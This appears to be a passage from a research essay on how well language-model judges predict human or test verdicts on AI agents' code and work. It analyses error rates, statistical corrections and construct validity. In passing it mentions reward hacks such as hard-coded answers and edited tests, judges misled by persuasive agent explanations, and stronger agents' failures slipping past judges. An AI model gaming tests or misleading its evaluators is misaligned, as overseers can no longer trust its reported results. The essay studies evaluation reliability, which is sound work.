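Maintainers' decisions are easier to collect than authors' grades. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used 1,130 security-related pull requests that AI agents had written and maintainers had merged or closed. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the outcome for 339 of them. Maintainers had rejected 38.3% of those 339.

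GPT-4o-mini predicted the maintainers' decisions with 60% accuracy, slightly below the 61.7% that always predicting a merge would have achieved. It caught only 18% of the rejections, so its false-accept rate was 82%. Its overall accuracy implies a true-accept rate of about 86%, which gives a Youden's index of about 0.04. Its predictions therefore hardly depended on whether the maintainers had accepted the work. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 54%.

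GPT-4o-mini was already old when the study appeared, and it saw only the title and the first 300 words of the description, without any code. A simple text classifier trained on past decisions did better, at 71%. Classifiers in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also ranked requests better than a majority baseline. They used features known at submission, though using these requires no insight into what the maintainer wanted.

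A later study, *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), gave a newer model far more to work with. It collected 15,895 versions of proposed additions to Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the programming language Lean. Lean checks proofs automatically, and every version had passed the project's automatic checks. Reviewers still had to decide whether each addition belonged in the library, based on whether it was general enough, followed the naming conventions and fitted the code around it.

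Xie and colleagues labelled a version as ready if the project merged it, and as not ready if the contributor revised it before the merge or the project never accepted it. They then tested GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, on 500 versions of each kind. The agent could read the repository, style guidance, automated diagnostics, and the proposal's title and description. It could not see reviewers' comments, the web or the project's later history, any of which might have revealed the answer.

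GPT-5.4 recognised 92.0% of the versions that were ready and 12.0% of those that were not, giving it a balanced accuracy of 52%, compared with 50% for a program that always accepts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, returned a usable answer for 56.2% of the cases. The four smaller models that Xie and colleagues tested without repository access did no better, and the strongest recognised 2.3% of the versions that were not ready.

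Some versions labelled as not ready were probably acceptable, because a contributor may revise a version on her own initiative, or to fix a detail that a reviewer would have let through. But GPT-5.4 accepted versions of both kinds at nearly the same rate, and wrong labels can't explain much of that result unless most of the labels are wrong.

Youden's index was therefore about the same for GPT-5.4 with the full code as for GPT-4o-mini with a description. The two studies used different projects and different kinds of work, so newer models may still have improved. Access to the code was not enough, however, for a 2026 model to predict what Mathlib's reviewers would hold back.

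### Panels and written criteria

Models match human verdicts more often when people have agreed on what counts as acceptable. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), human raters assessed 115 patches, agreed unanimously on 81, and discussed the other 34 until they reached a consensus. The judge model, which used a rubric, differed from the final consensus on 25 patches, wrongly accepting 22 of them.

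The judge made errors more often on the patches that people also found hard. It wrongly accepted 14 of the 34 disputed patches (41%) and 8 of the 81 clear ones (10%). Nine of its 25 errors were about whether to accept changes that went beyond the problem the patch was meant to fix, which the raters had also disagreed about. Another 10 errors are harder to excuse, because the judge overlooked or misapplied something in the rubric.

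A newer judge did well on narrower questions. *ShellBench* (2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol to score AI agents on everyday computer tasks, with rubrics split into narrow criteria. Annotators graded a sample of 290 decisions on single criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and reached a consensus on 278. GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts matched theirs on 250 of these (89.9%, kappa 0.75). It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed.

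These error rates depend on how the researchers drew the sample, because they chose decisions partly by the judge's verdict. The shares of the judge's passes and fails that annotators confirmed are more dependable. Annotators confirmed 186 of the 198 passes (94%) and 64 of the 80 fails (80%). The judge was too strict on safety criteria, where annotators confirmed only 10 of its 17 fails.

Agreement on single criteria also overstates agreement on whole solutions. If a judge were independently right on each of a task's ten criteria 90% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. An author who accepts a solution only when it meets every requirement would often disagree with such a judge.

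### A judge that misses acceptable alternatives

A judge can also make almost all of its errors in the other direction. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) studied merge conflicts, which arise when two programmers change the same lines of a program in different ways and somebody has to combine the changes. An earlier benchmark had collected real conflicts from Java projects, the developers' resolutions, and the outputs of five automatic merging tools. People had labelled whether each output was desirable, but these labels are not verdicts from the developers who resolved the conflicts.

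Shen gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the conflict, the tool's output and the developer's resolution, and asked whether the output was an acceptable match in meaning. The results across 292 labelled outputs were as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found it acceptable | 117 | 64 | 181 |
| People found it unacceptable | 0 | 111 | 111 |

The judge accepted 64.6% of the acceptable outputs (its true-accept rate, which Shen calls recall) and none of the 111 unacceptable ones, so its precision was 100%. With a sample that small, its underlying false-accept rate could still be as high as about 3%.

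An acceptance from this judge is strong evidence that people would approve the output, but a rejection is only weak evidence that they wouldn't, because people had approved 64 of the 175 outputs it rejected (37%). Some of these errors occurred because the extracted text sometimes covered 2 lines of the developer's version and 24 of the tool's. Others occurred because the judge compares every output with the developer's resolution. Developers usually commit one resolution even when several would be acceptable, so the judge rejects some of the acceptable alternatives.

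In the task of finding a median, such a judge would probably reject Solution A if the reference solution returned the upper value, even if the author had no preference. The judge is least useful when a flawed test has rejected good work, because it is likely to reject that work too.

This strictness had a large effect on Shen's main result. For conflicts that needed human judgement, the judge accepted 27 of 49 new resolutions by GPT-5.4 (55%) and 29 of 47 by Gemini 3.5 Flash (62%). Shen regards these figures as lower bounds. If the judge's error rates were the same as before, the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise the acceptance rates to about 85% and 96%.

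There is some evidence that the error rates did change. Five of the models' resolutions failed an automatic check of the code's structure, three because a parser could not read the result and two because they declared something twice. The judge accepted four of these five, although it had made no false accepts on the merging tools' outputs. The figures of 55% and 62% are therefore not guaranteed lower bounds.

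The strictness may also affect agents unequally. In one conflict from MyBatis, a Java library, the developer had kept one side's version. Both models instead wrote a reasonable combination of the two sides, which the judge counted as a miss, while a fixed rule that always takes the right-hand version matched the developer. An agent that often writes valid solutions different from the developer's will score lower with this judge than an equally good agent that tends to write what the developer wrote.

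A reference solution can also mislead a judge if it contains a mistake, because the judge may treat the mistake as a requirement. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that official solutions brought models' marks closer to those of human markers, while deliberately false solutions made the models' marks less accurate. This suggests that the models followed whatever solution they received.

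### Test results as the reference

The most detailed evidence on code uses test results. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) examines 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all made with the same simple agent program but mostly with different models. Three judge models assessed each agent's patches for the same 250 issues, 8,743 patches in total. The judges saw the project name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests or a reference solution. They then said whether the patch resolved the issue.

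Error rates varied by agent. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 65.7% of the patches that had failed the tests and rejected 9.6% of those that had passed. GPT-5 mini accepted 66.0% and rejected 13.1%, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% and rejected 22.2%. The best detector in RH-Detect did far better, with 93.1% accuracy on mostly constructed reward hacks. A faulty patch from an honest attempt contains no hard-coded answer or edited test for a judge to notice.

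The next table sets GPT-6 Sol beside the judges from the other studies.

| Study | Reference verdict | Judge | What the judge saw | Acceptable work accepted | Unacceptable work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and colleagues | maintainers' decisions | GPT-4o-mini | title and description | 86% | 82% |
| Xie and colleagues | merge history | GPT-5.4 | code, repository and description | 92% | up to 88% |
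| Li | test results | GPT-6 Sol | issue and patch | 78% | 40% |
| *ShellBench* | annotators | GPT-6.1 Sol | narrow criteria and submission | 92% | 16% |
| Shen | people's labels | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | developer's resolution and tool's output | 65% | 0% |

The two judges that accepted the least bad work were given a written criterion or the developer's own answer. The judges that had to infer what would be acceptable accepted 40% to 88% of the bad work. The tasks, models and mixes of solutions also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of this information. But the pattern gives reason to doubt that a judge that scores well with written criteria would also do well at predicting an author's verdict from the task alone.

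Some of the acceptances that Li counts as false may be correct, since OpenAI's audit found that many of this benchmark's tests reject working solutions. To check, he had another model, GPT-5.5, review 175 failed patches that at least two of the judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 saw the maintainers' patch and the tests but not the results. It disagreed with the test result for 41 patches (23%), and for 18 of those it rated the tests as stricter than the issue. Adjusting for such errors lowered the judges' average false-accept rates by only 2 to 4 points. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no person has yet reviewed the patches. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers.

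### Stronger agents' failures are harder to catch

The judges accepted failed patches more often when more capable agents wrote them. To rule out that strong and weak agents were failing on different issues, Li compared failed patches for the same issue. The rank correlation between an agent's test pass rate and how readily a judge accepted its failed patches was between 0.76 and 0.87, depending on the judge. Judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

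He then repeated the analysis on eight submissions made with OpenHands, a different agent program, and found the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.94, so the pattern is not limited to one agent program. But the new submissions cover the same 250 issues and differ in many ways besides capability, so the result does not show that making an agent more capable causes judges to miss more of its errors.

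One possible cause is that the tests are wrong more often about strong agents, in which case the judges would be right to accept those patches. GPT-5.5's reviews did not support this explanation, because how often it disagreed with the tests was unrelated to the agents' pass rates.

Another possibility is that stronger agents write more persuasive summaries. Agents usually end with a message describing what they did, and many judging setups show it to the judge. The judges in the main study never saw these messages, so the messages can't have caused the pattern there, but they could make it worse in practice. Li tested this on 100 issues and 21 agents. Each judge assessed every patch under three conditions, in random order: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a closing message the same agent had written for a different issue.

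He had predicted that the agent's own message would raise the acceptance of failed patches. Acceptance changed by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, all well within chance. The 95% intervals rule out increases of more than about 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. This is compatible with *ImpossibleBench*, where a persuasive explanation misled a judge, because that judge saw a record of the whole run and a single example does not show the average effect.

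Li's third prediction was also wrong. On web-browsing tasks, where experts had supplied the reference verdicts, judges had been more likely to accept a failure if other agents had succeeded at the same task. Li suspected that these failures were near misses that looked like solutions, and he predicted the same for code. Instead, judges accepted failed patches less often on issues that many other agents had solved, perhaps because those issues were easier to judge.

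The cause is unknown, but a false-accept rate measured on last year's agents probably understates the rate for this year's.

### Why an old correction can worsen a comparison

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. If the judge's error rates change with the agent, correcting later versions' scores with error rates measured only on the old version's solutions can make those scores less accurate.

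In the example with 200 solutions, the author accepted 60% of the old agent's work. The model's true-accept rate was 91.7% and its false-accept rate was 40%, so it predicted acceptance for 71%. Suppose the author would also accept 60% of a new agent's solutions, but its bad solutions are more convincing and the false-accept rate rises to 55%. The model then predicts acceptance for

0.60 × 0.917 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.77

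of the new agent's solutions. Without any correction, the new agent looks 6 points better than the old one, although the two are equally good. Correcting with the old error rates gives

(0.77 − 0.40)/0.517 = 0.716

so the new agent now looks 11.6 points better. The correction has almost doubled the error.

The reason is that the correction divides by Youden's index, J. An uncorrected comparison contains two errors. The judge shrinks the real difference between the agents, and any change in its error rates adds a shift:

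uncorrected difference = J × true difference + shift

corrected difference = true difference + shift/J

Here the true difference is zero and the shift is 0.40 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.06. The correction magnifies the shift. It also removes the shrinkage, but that does not matter when the agents are equally good. The correction is more useful when the agents are far apart in quality. If the author would accept 80% of the new agent's solutions, the true difference would be 20 points, the uncorrected difference 13.3 and the corrected one 25.8, so the correction would help slightly. Successive versions of an agent are usually close in quality, and that is when the correction increases the error most.

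Li measured this on 20 pairs of successive configurations, mostly newer models replacing older ones, with each of the three judges, for 60 comparisons in total. On average, the uncorrected difference was 3.8 points away from the difference in test results. Correcting with the old version's error rates increased the average gap to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

| Judge | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected |
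|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The size of this effect is specific to Li's study for several reasons. His judges were weak, with a median Youden's index between 0.19 and 0.38, and dividing by 0.19 multiplies every error by more than five. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected acceptance rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to cut it off at the limit. Almost a quarter of his bootstrap samples were unusable because the judge's index in them was not positive.

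The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so some of the damage would have occurred even with a judge whose error rates never changed. In Li's simulations of such judges, the corrected error was on average 1.7 times the uncorrected error. The real ratio was 5.2, higher than in any of the simulations, so changing error rates must account for much of the damage.

A better judge's error might rise less. Claude Opus 5.5's average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it assessed, but an outage at the provider limited it to about 87% of them, so Li treats its results as descriptive. He also kept his analysis plan in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify when he made each decision, and he added some analyses after seeing results.

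Uncorrected scores can also mislead. In one pair, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a solve rate 0.4 points lower than the old one according to the tests, but 8.0 points higher according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol. Both gains were statistically significant. The judges were better at putting all 35 agents in rough order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the order from the tests. That is good enough for a leaderboard with wide gaps, but not for choosing between two similar versions.

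### A judge stricter than the reference

Error rates can also differ between agents because one agent has a habit the other lacks. Li found a clear case in τ-bench, where agents play customer-service staff and the benchmark checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state. By this check, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher.

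These agents' written policy forbids using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the database check doesn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol had instructions to consider whether the agent followed the policy, and it cited this rule in 32% of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's.

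Li counts these rejections as errors because he uses the database as his reference. The policy's author might agree with the judge. She may have considered the rule essential, or she may have included it for technical reasons and not minded when an agent broke it. We would need her verdict on a few of the conversations to find out, because we can't learn this from the database or from more judge models.

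To compare two versions of an agent, Li recommends collecting fresh reference verdicts on both versions' solutions to the same randomly chosen tasks. Using a judge then saves little work. Suppose the two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. In a pool of 300 tasks, detecting the difference with the usual 80% chance requires labels for about 217 tasks without a judge, and 202 with a judge as informative as the typical one on the web-browsing tasks. The saving would be even smaller for programming, where Li's judges were less informative.

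## Checking that the score reflects inference of intent

In the 200-solution example, a model correctly predicts 79% of a task author's verdicts. This score shows how often the model matched the author, but not why. The model may have worked out what the author wanted. It may also have learned that reviewers tend to accept tidy, well-described patches, remembered the project's history, or assumed that the author shares its preferences. Each of these could produce 79% on one collection of tasks and a much lower score on the next.

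### From prediction to interpretation

Psychologists have long faced this problem. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation and a description of the experiment are enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating. But the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation of the score, and other interpretations are possible. The test might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

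If the test measures ambition, its scores should correlate with students' career aims, and if it measures anxiety, with their friends' ratings of how tense they are. In the example, the scores correlate at 0.45 with the ratings and hardly at all with career aims, so Cronbach and Meehl reject the ambition interpretation and accept the anxiety one. They add that researchers can adopt such an interpretation but never prove it.

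Likewise, the 79% describes how well the model predicted this author's verdicts on these solutions. That may be enough for a company that only wants to know which patches will pass review. The claim that the model inferred the author's intention is an interpretation that needs evidence against alternative explanations.

Builders of AI benchmarks often skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected 0.52 on average). Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any other skills a task requires.

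For predicted verdicts, the most obvious such skill is reading code. A model that can't work out what Solution B returns can't predict the author's verdict on it. Comparing many models can show whether the verdict score measures anything beyond this skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability should rank the models in a similar order (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity).

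BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, did badly on this check. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

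A researcher could rank a dozen or more models on verdicts in cases with flawed tests, on verdicts in underspecified cases, and on a simple code-reading task, predicting what a program returns. If both verdict rankings resemble the code-reading ranking more than they resemble each other, the verdict score is probably measuring code reading. A failed check is easier to interpret than a passed one, because strong models tend to do well at everything. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed as closely as rankings on two benchmarks of the same ability.

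### Surface cues

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, from July 2026, shows how well a predictor can do without inferring what the maintainer wanted. Its classifiers used the length of the title and description, the number of lines and files changed, the project's popularity, the time of submission and a few similar signals, but did not analyse what the code does. The best one was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

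| | Accuracy | F1 score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.0% | 0.958 | 0.676 |
| Logistic regression | 77.2% | 0.866 | 0.617 |
| Always predict a merge | 91.8% | 0.957 | 0.500 |

The forest's 92% accuracy is about the same as it would get by predicting that every pull request was merged, since maintainers had merged 91.8% of them. Its precision and recall imply that it caught only about 4% of the rejections. Its AUROC of 0.676 is a more useful measure, and it shows that the cues carry some information. The lengths of the description and title mattered more than most measures of the change itself.

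A language model with an AUROC of 0.68 on this record would therefore have matched a classifier that did not use the code's behaviour. To check for this, a study can train a similar classifier on its own cases and report the classifier's score beside the model's. The classifier should also take the test result as an input, since that is the strongest cue in many collections. In the 200-solution example, the model's AUROC was 0.80. If the classifier reaches 0.70 on tasks held out from training, the model's advantage over it is 0.10, much smaller than its 0.30 advantage over guessing.

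The baseline shows how well the cues can predict acceptance, but not whether the model relied on them. A model may also use cues that the classifier lacks, such as the tone of the comments. Some cues, such as patch size, are fair evidence of what the author would accept, because a maintainer may object to a patch for being too large.

Changing the model's input gives more direct evidence. If the model predicts just as well when it sees the solution without the specification, its predictions depend little on what the author asked for. The researcher can also compare only solutions to the same task, so no feature of the task or project can help the model tell them apart. Solutions A and B are short functions that differ in about one line, so a classifier that counts lines and files has almost no basis for distinguishing them.

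The pull-request classifiers' errors suggest which cases to collect. Some requests had clear titles and small changes, but reviewers found faulty logic or missing tests. Others touched many files and looked risky, but maintainers accepted them quickly because such changes were routine in that project. A model that understands what maintainers want should do better than the classifiers on both kinds of request.

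### Memory of past decisions

Developers can collect the history of public repositories as training data, so a language model may have seen the merged fix, the review discussion, and any later repair. If it remembers that a maintainer merged a particular patch, its correct prediction is not evidence that it inferred intent.

Collecting new verdicts on new solutions removes that problem, but the model may still remember the old task's reference solution, which the researcher may have chosen to withhold. In the median task, showing the model a reference solution that returns 3 raised the best estimate for Solution B from 0.80 to 1.00. A model that remembered this solution would gain the same advantage without anyone noticing. The tasks themselves therefore have to be new or private.

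Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items unpublished and testing for contamination, which is the presence of test material in training data. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models had steadily improved. Models scored significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind, and Bean and colleagues think this was probably because of contamination.

New tasks can create a different problem if models write them. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to write code-completion tasks based on patterns in how developers use such tools. The researchers discarded 41 of the 2,052 candidates because they closely resembled tasks in public benchmarks, and the final benchmark has 1,800. This check reduces copying, but it covers only known benchmarks, not the models' training data. A task that a model wrote also has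 no human author whose intention another model could infer. People reviewed the tasks for realism and difficulty, but they didn't write them to express something they wanted.

A researcher can estimate the effect of memory by comparing a model's scores on old tasks and on tasks written after its training data ended. Suppose the model scores 79% on the old tasks and 70% on the new ones. The new tasks might be harder, so she also needs to test a model whose training data ended before either set became public. If that model scores 68% on the old tasks and 66% on the new ones, difficulty explains about two points of the first model's nine-point drop, and memory may explain the other seven.

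She would need about 190 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point drop, assuming five solutions to each task and the same correlation between those solutions as before. A study with 40 could easily miss the drop.

### The model's own taste

Cronbach and Meehl describe "empathy" tests in which a person observed a stranger briefly and then predicted how the stranger would answer a questionnaire. Psychologists took accurate predictions as a sign of empathy, but a mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on traits of the observer that affected how she saw everybody. The scores therefore couldn't show that she had understood this particular stranger. For example, an observer who expects everyone to answer as she would will do well whenever the strangers happen to resemble her.

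A language model can succeed the same way. Suppose a model defaults to the ordinary median and predicts that every author will accept Solution A and reject B and C. With the mix of authors assumed earlier, and before anyone sees a test, the model is right about A for 95% of authors, about B for 80% and about C for all of them. It averages 92% without using any information about individual authors.

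Kumarappan and colleagues found signs of such preferences in a judge model. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate code completions for relevance and helpfulness on a combined scale from 0 to 10, and compared its ratings with the average rating from three human annotators on 450 completions. The ratings agreed well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but differed by more than two points in 50 cases.

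| What happened | Cases | Judge's rating compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed a subtle logical error | 19 | higher |
| The judge rewarded extra code that the task did not call for | 12 | higher |
| The judge marked down short but accurate documentation | 13 | lower |
| The judge marked down an unusual but correct style | 6 | lower |

The 19 missed errors are failures to read the code. The other 31 cases look more like a difference in standards, since the judge favoured more code, fuller documentation and conventional style. But the annotators were not task authors, and some authors would welcome the extra validation that the annotators penalised. Kumarappan and colleagues examined only the large disagreements, so the counts don't show how often taste affected the other 400 ratings.

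To separate taste from inference, a researcher can give the same specification and tests to authors with different stated purposes and see whether the model's predictions change. For the median task with a test that expects 3, the two purposes might be:

- "I use this function to check homework answers against a statistics textbook."
- "My program uses the result to look up a record, so it has to be one of the numbers in the list."

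The author who checks homework should accept Solution A and reject B, because 3 was a mistake in her test. The author who looks up records should accept B and reject A. A model with a fixed preference predicts the same verdict on Solution B for both authors, so it is right once in every such pair. Its accuracy is 50%, which could be mistaken for weak evidence that it infers intent, but it never gets both verdicts in a pair right. A model that guesses at random gets both right in 25% of pairs, and one that uses the authors' purposes correctly gets both right in every pair.

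The collection also needs pairs in which the verdict should stay the same. Both authors would reject Solution C, so a model that reverses its prediction whenever the purpose changes would get one of the two verdicts wrong. The researcher should still ask real authors for the verdicts, because an author who checks homework might unexpectedly accept B, for instance if the textbook uses the upper value.

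The pairs show whether the model uses information about the author. But stating the author's purpose in plain words makes the task much easier than usual, because real authors rarely explain themselves so clearly. The researcher can make the pairs harder by replacing the stated purpose with evidence in the code, such as another function that computes the median and uses it to look up a record. If the model's predictions still change in the right direction, it has inferred the purpose from the code.

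### Fluent explanations

Asking a model to explain its verdict, as a check on its understanding, may change the verdict, and not always for the better. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models more than 700 correct Python samples from three benchmarks and asked whether each program met its description. They asked for a verdict alone, for a verdict and an explanation, or for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program if the model had found a fault. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, the models recognised the following shares of the correct programs:

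| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

Jin and Chen suggest that having to justify and repair a program biases a model toward treating it as faulty. The effect was much larger for GPT-4o than for the other models. It also had exceptions, such as on MBPP, another of the benchmarks, where asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an explanation raised its score from 56.9% to 66.1%.

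The kind of explanation a model gives may matter more than whether it gives one. Models often scored higher when asked to summarise what the description required, summarise what the code did, and then compare the two. This prompt raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval to 85.4%, though it lowered Gemini's on MBPP from 66.5% to 62.5%.

All three models are several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. Testing newer models would not fix the design's other weakness, which is that every program was correct. The scores are therefore true-accept rates, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. METR's ten "no" answers from o3 have the opposite problem, because there are no answers about honest plans to compare them with. A prompt that raises the share of correct programs a model recognises may only make it more lenient. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment,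 the instruction to look for bugs similarly made GPT-5.2-Codex mostly stricter.

A study of predicted verdicts can measure the effect of explanations by asking for verdicts with and without them, on both acceptable and unacceptable solutions, and comparing Youden's index (the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate). If explanations raise both rates by the same amount, the model has become more lenient but no better at telling acceptable solutions from unacceptable ones.

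The explanation needs a separate test, because a reader may find it convincing even if it is wrong. (In Li's experiment, agents' closing messages did not sway judge models on average, but people may react differently.) One test is to give the explanation to a second reader and have them predict the author's verdicts on solutions it doesn't discuss. A reader given "She wants a value that is in the list" would expect her to reject the average and perhaps accept the lower median, but "She wants sensible results" wouldn't help them predict either verdict. If readers with the explanation predict no better than readers who have only the task, the explanation contains no useful information about the author.

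Even a useful explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Jin and Chen's instructions listed the verdict first and the explanation second, so a model that followed them in order gave its verdict before it wrote any reasons. The second reader's predictions measure whether the explanation is true of the author, but they don't show that the model's own prediction depended on it.

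### Labels from a similar model

Researchers often save money by having a language model supply the reference verdicts. In RH-Detect, for example, people checked only 19% of the labels behind the detector scores. When the model under test and the labeling model make the same mistake about an author's intent, the mistake counts as correct and raises the score.

Suppose the model under test matches the author on 79% of the solutions and the labelling model matches her on 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two models agree with each other on 70% of the solutions. If they never make a mistake on the same solution, they agree on 64%, and if the model under test also makes every mistake the labelling model makes, they agree on 94%. The measured score, which is this rate of agreement, can therefore lie anywhere between 64% and 94% while the model's accuracy at predicting the author stays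 at 79%.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. In their example, a psychologist tests whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are rigid by comparing the results with a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid, and the deciding factor was that the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. The rating is another measurement of the same trait by a different method, just as a labelling model's verdict is a second prediction of what the task author would say.

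Desai and colleagues found a related effect when they examined whether benchmarks ranked models similarly because they claimed to measure the same thing or because they scored answers the same way. Scoring by a judge model was the stronger predictor of similarity, with a coefficient of 0.53. Once they had accounted for it, a shared subject did not increase the similarity (−0.06). The result concerns rankings, so it doesn't show that judge models share particular errors. Benchmarks that use judge models also tend to ask for longer answers, which may explain part of the similarity.

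To check this directly, evaluators can get author verdicts on a random sample and look at the solutions that the labelling model misjudged. For example, the labelling model might misjudge 30 of 200 solutions, and the tested model might have a 21% error rate. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect the tested model to misjudge about six of those 30. If it misjudges 20, the two models share errors. Some overlap is natural, because some solutions are hard for anyone to judge. Running the same comparison with a model from another developer, or with several engineers, shows how much overlap to expect from difficulty alone.

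Kumarappan and colleagues tested whether models did better on tasks written by a model from the same developer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek wrote the tasks, and the evaluated models included newer ones from all three companies. The researchers fitted a statistical model to every pass and fail, allowing for the evaluated model, the source of the task, the programming language, and other factors. Sharing a developer with the task's source had only a small, statistically insignificant effect. The rankings of the evaluated models also barely depended on which company's model had written the tasks (the lowest correlation between rankings was 0.91).

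That result is reassuring about who wrote the tasks, but it doesn't cover who supplied the verdicts, because those came from running code. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public material, as Kumarappan and colleagues acknowledge, so they may share mistakes that a comparison between developers can't reveal.

### Authors who had not made up their minds

All of these checks assume that the author had an intention for the model to infer, but sometimes she didn't. The author of the median task may never have thought about empty lists, and may decide whether she likes Solution E returning None only when she sees it. Seeing a solution can also change her intention. She may have wanted the ordinary median until Solution B made her realise that her program needs a number from the list. In either case, a model that correctly predicts her judgment has predicted a decision,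 and it is unclear whether it has inferred an intention.

Whether the score reflects inference of intent depends partly on what an intention is. Cronbach and Meehl define a psychological attribute by what a person who has it will, with some probability, do in a given situation. On that view, an author can intend something she has never thought about. If she would reject Solution F when shown that it returns 0 for an empty list, then her intent already excluded it, and a model given the purpose of her program can infer this.

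This view is plausible for Solution F, but it is harder to defend when the verdict depends on accidents, such as the order in which the author sees the solutions. Suppose she would accept None if she saw Solution E first, but reject it if she had just seen D raise an error. Then she has no stable disposition either way. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about tests: a score that swings widely with passing influences is little use for learning what a person is typically like. Researchers can test for this by showing the same solutions to different authors in different orders. If the order changes the acceptance rate, some of the verdicts were formed on the spot, but the experiment can't identify which ones.

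The simplest response is to use the criteria the task author wrote down before she saw any solution, and to report the model's accuracy separately for the verdicts they settle. Suppose they settle 150 of the 200 verdicts, and the model correctly predicts 125 of those (83%) and 33 of the other 50 (66%). The 83% is the better measure of inferred intention. But the 50 verdicts the criteria leave open probably include most of the edge cases, which were a large part of the reason for the study. Criteria also need interpreting. For example, it is debatable whether "must handle bad input sensibly" covers an empty list. And being asked for criteria may lead the author to think about empty lists for the first time, in which case the criteria record an intention she formed only because she was asked.

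Repeat verdicts show whether the author sticks to her decision, and they give the noise ceiling. A verdict that changes after a few weeks was probably not based on a firm intention. A verdict that stays the same is harder to interpret, because she may remember what she said or may have made up her mind only when she first saw the solution. Showing her a different program with the same behaviour makes it less likely that she is just remembering the code, but it doesn't reveal when she formed the preference.

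Another option is to let the author answer "undecided", so that the researcher doesn't record an arbitrary choice as a firm verdict. The model can predict "undecided" too. An author's "undecided" is ambiguous, however. One author may choose it because she would be happy with either result, although that really means she would accept both. Another may choose it because she needs more information or is tired of reviewing code. Leaving out the undecided cases can also inflate the model's accuracy. If the author is undecided about 20 of the 200 solutions and the model was right about only 10 of them, its accuracy rises from 79% on all 200 to 82% on the remaining 180. A maintainer also has to decide eventually, and the model's user may care most about her decisions in doubtful cases.

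The last response is to have the model predict a distribution, such as the share of authors who would accept each solution, instead of a single right answer. Bean and colleagues give similar advice for subjective labels, recommending metrics that preserve real differences between raters. The researcher could ask 20 engineers to treat the median task as their own and judge Solution E. If 13 of them accept it, a model that predicted 60% did well, although 20 verdicts estimate the true share only to within about 21 percentage points.

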